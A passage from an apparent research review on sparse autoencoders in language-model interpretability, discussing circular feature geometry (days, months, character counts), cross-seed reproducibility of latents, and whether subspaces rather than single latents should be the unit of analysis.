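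Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the circle. They gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and replaced the coordinates of the day within the plane found by the SAE. At layer 8, this shifted the model's logits (its raw scores) towards the answer for the substituted day by 2.01 on average. A plane fitted directly to that layer's activations gave a shift of 2.58. At layer 6, the SAE's plane from layer 8 gave a shift of 2.32, whereas the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that Mistral uses the plane, but they provide no evidence about the phases of the latents, because replacing both coordinates has the same effect whichever axes describe the plane, and the experiment did not compare SAEs from different seeds.

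Bhalla and colleagues examined how five SAE designs divide up curves in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For the days of the week, they used 420 prompts that combined a time with a day. They took points from the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded which latent fired most strongly at each. Latents for different days fired most strongly in different regions, as the ideal case predicts for seven separate points. The designs divided the space differently. Some of the latents for years fired on years ten apart because they responded to the last digit.

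The SAEs did not reach the ideal solution, however. For each curve, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one by one to see how many they needed to reconstruct it. Reconstruction quality levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the curve's dimension. They call this *dilution* because the reconstruction is spread across many overlapping latents.

Their comparison between SAEs is more relevant to rotation. The decoder directions matched poorly, as did the coefficients on random text, but the coefficients matched well on the points of one curve. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from latents unrelated to the curves. However, the SAEs differed in design and size, so the comparison cannot distinguish a rotated dictionary from one that splits concepts more finely.

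*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a curve that, unlike a circle, has ends. The paper studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. The model tracks how many characters it has written since the last line break. Its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six principal components contain 95% of the curve's variance.

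Ten features cover this curve, out of 10 million in a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Usually two are active at a time, and features for higher counts cover wider ranges. The reconstructed curve has slight kinks near the feature directions, as expected when neighbouring directions reconstruct the points between them. Replacing the activation within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line.

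Gurnee and colleagues report that these features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the line width. We would expect less agreement on a ring. But the character count has a beginning, and its resolution changes along the curve, so shifting all the features equally along it would change the loss. The result shows that positions can be reproducible when the data have no rotational symmetry, but not whether they are reproducible when the data are symmetric.

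In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how words are arranged before an SAE is involved. They trained small autoencoders, which unlike an SAE have fewer hidden dimensions than inputs, to compress lists of which words appear in a passage. If column i of W is the vector for word i, and f lists the words present, the reconstruction is WᵀWf plus a constant, with negative values replaced by zero. Replacing W by RW, where R is a rotation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the loss does not determine the orientation of the hidden space.

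Twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a ring were arranged in a circle with up to five hidden dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and all perpendicular to each other with twelve. In a version trained on 10,000 words from Wikipedia with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the months formed a circle. With more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape.

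If the vectors for the twelve months are perpendicular and have length 1, their Gram matrix is the identity, which has a single eigenvalue repeated twelve times. The spectral prediction therefore allows any set of twelve perpendicular axes, but an SAE with twelve latents still has only one best dictionary, with one latent for each month. Prieto and colleagues did not compare seeds or train SAEs on these networks, but their results show that the symmetry in an SAE's training data can depend on how tightly the network compresses its words.

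### SAEs trained from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. On one layer of Pythia 160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

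Many of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima of the SAE loss. They also mention that different runs might use different straight directions to describe the same curved feature, but they did not test this.

Rotation within a plane cannot explain these figures. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°. If an SAE has four evenly spaced latents in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45° of one of them, and with twelve latents the limit is 15°. Two dictionaries that differ only by such a rotation would therefore count as agreeing. The unshared latents must come from other causes or from subspaces with more dimensions. In the four-dimensional space of a torus's slowest waves, for example, eight latents along the positive and negative axes can all be at least 60°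 from a given direction.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested directly for shared subspaces in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For each latent, they counted how many of the other runs contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of those runs contained a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

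The table gives their results for several designs. *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set coefficients below it to zero.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

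The pattern fits the calculation for the months, in which an L1 penalty selects particular phases and TopK with spare capacity does not. Allowing more active latents also makes TopK less stable, as expected if the extra capacity lets more dictionaries perform equally well. But this is weak evidence about rotation, because the L1 SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately and the designs differ in other ways that could affect stability.

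The evidence for shared subspaces comes from comparing all the unstable latents of one run with those of another. The leading directions of one set explained the other set almost as well as the set they came from. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often learn different bases for a shared region of activation space.

The unstable latents occupy a large region, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The GPT-2 activations here have 768 dimensions, so the region spans roughly 450 to 500 of them. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of a vector's squared length on average. The result shows that unstable latents are concentrated in certain parts of the space, but not that they are rotated copies of one another within small eigenspaces.

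The unstable latents also differ from the months in what they respond to. Their automatic descriptions mention substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions.

Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. They built the data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 were generic and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen directions. The SAEs recovered the generic directions almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

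Even here, rotation is only part of the explanation. If each SAE had four well-spread latents in the plane, every latent there would have had a match, so the learned latents must have been too few, bunched together or tilted out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises from a choice of basis.

A better test would use a concept whose geometry is known, such as the months. A researcher could train SAEs from several seeds, select the latents that fire on months, and compare the planes they span and their phases. If rotation is the cause, the planes should agree, and the phases should all differ by the same angle between any two seeds. With enough latents, the months should show little rotation, because each month gets its own latent. Hue should show more, because it is continuous and has no separate points for latents to align with.

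### Latents or subspaces as units

If several dictionaries describe the same circle equally well, the plane is a more natural unit of analysis than the latent. Bhalla and colleagues recommend this approach more generally for curved sets of activations, and Engels and colleagues question whether single latents are the right units for understanding a model's computations. The experiments on Mistral and Claude support them, since replacing the coordinates in a whole subspace changed the models' answers without requiring a choice of axes.

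*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) trains an SAE whose dictionary consists of blocks of directions. For each activation, the SAE keeps only the few blocks with the largest contributions, so one block can represent an entire circle. If D_k holds the decoder directions of a block and E_k its encoder directions, replacing D_k by D_kQ and E_k by QᵀE_k, for any orthogonal matrix Q, changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The method is therefore designed to recover only the subspace that a block spans, not particular axes within it. Under the paper's assumptions, the best solution does recover this subspace.

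With an ordinary SAE, one first has to decide which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most important latents for each of three concepts and compared ways of grouping them. Grouping by cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, although it had worked for Engels and colleagues. One possible reason is that three latents spread evenly around a circle are 120° apart, so their cosines are negative, whereas latents in a dense set have neighbours with similar directions. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, separated the concepts better.

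*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead divides the decoder directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The number of groups has to be chosen in advance, and the paper uses 512 and 768. It keeps only groups with at least three dimensions, so it would discard latents whose directions lay exactly in one plane. A search for circles would need a lower minimum.

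The dimension of the subspace is also a choice. For the months, two dimensions give the circle and four add the two waves with two cycles per year, while three would include only one of those waves. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice with an artificial ring of points that resemble only their near neighbours. They keep the five leading eigenvectors, which are the constant and two complete pairs. Similarity then falls with distance, becomes negative and rises again further away, which they call "ringing". The same pattern appears among the character-count features, so some relations between latents reflect how many dimensions the model uses.

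When a network packs many features into limited space, a subspace found through one concept, such as the plane of the months, may also overlap with other features. Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing a subspace can therefore remove other information too. They consider this less likely for the character count, which is active at almost every position in the text.

Subspaces also don't always reproduce better than latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds on a model that predicts protein structure. For each concept, it selected up to eight latents in each SAE by how closely their firing matched a latent in the first SAE, then measured the overlap between the subspaces they spanned. An overlap of 1 means identical subspaces, and eight random latents would give about 0.02 on average. The overlap was only 0.13 for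 certain protein motifs, compared with 0.36 for individual amino acids whose latents' firing agreed across seeds about as well. A rotation within a fixed subspace would have left the overlap at 1, so the subspaces themselves differ between SAEs.

Replacing latents with subspaces can also discard information. A dictionary with one latent per month shows that the activations fall into twelve separate groups, but the plane alone does not, because twelve points on a circle span the same plane as the whole circle. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday than plain "Monday" does, and "very late on Monday" lies nearer to Tuesday. A latent for each day would summarize the plain names well, but the positions between them are easier to describe as angles in the plane.
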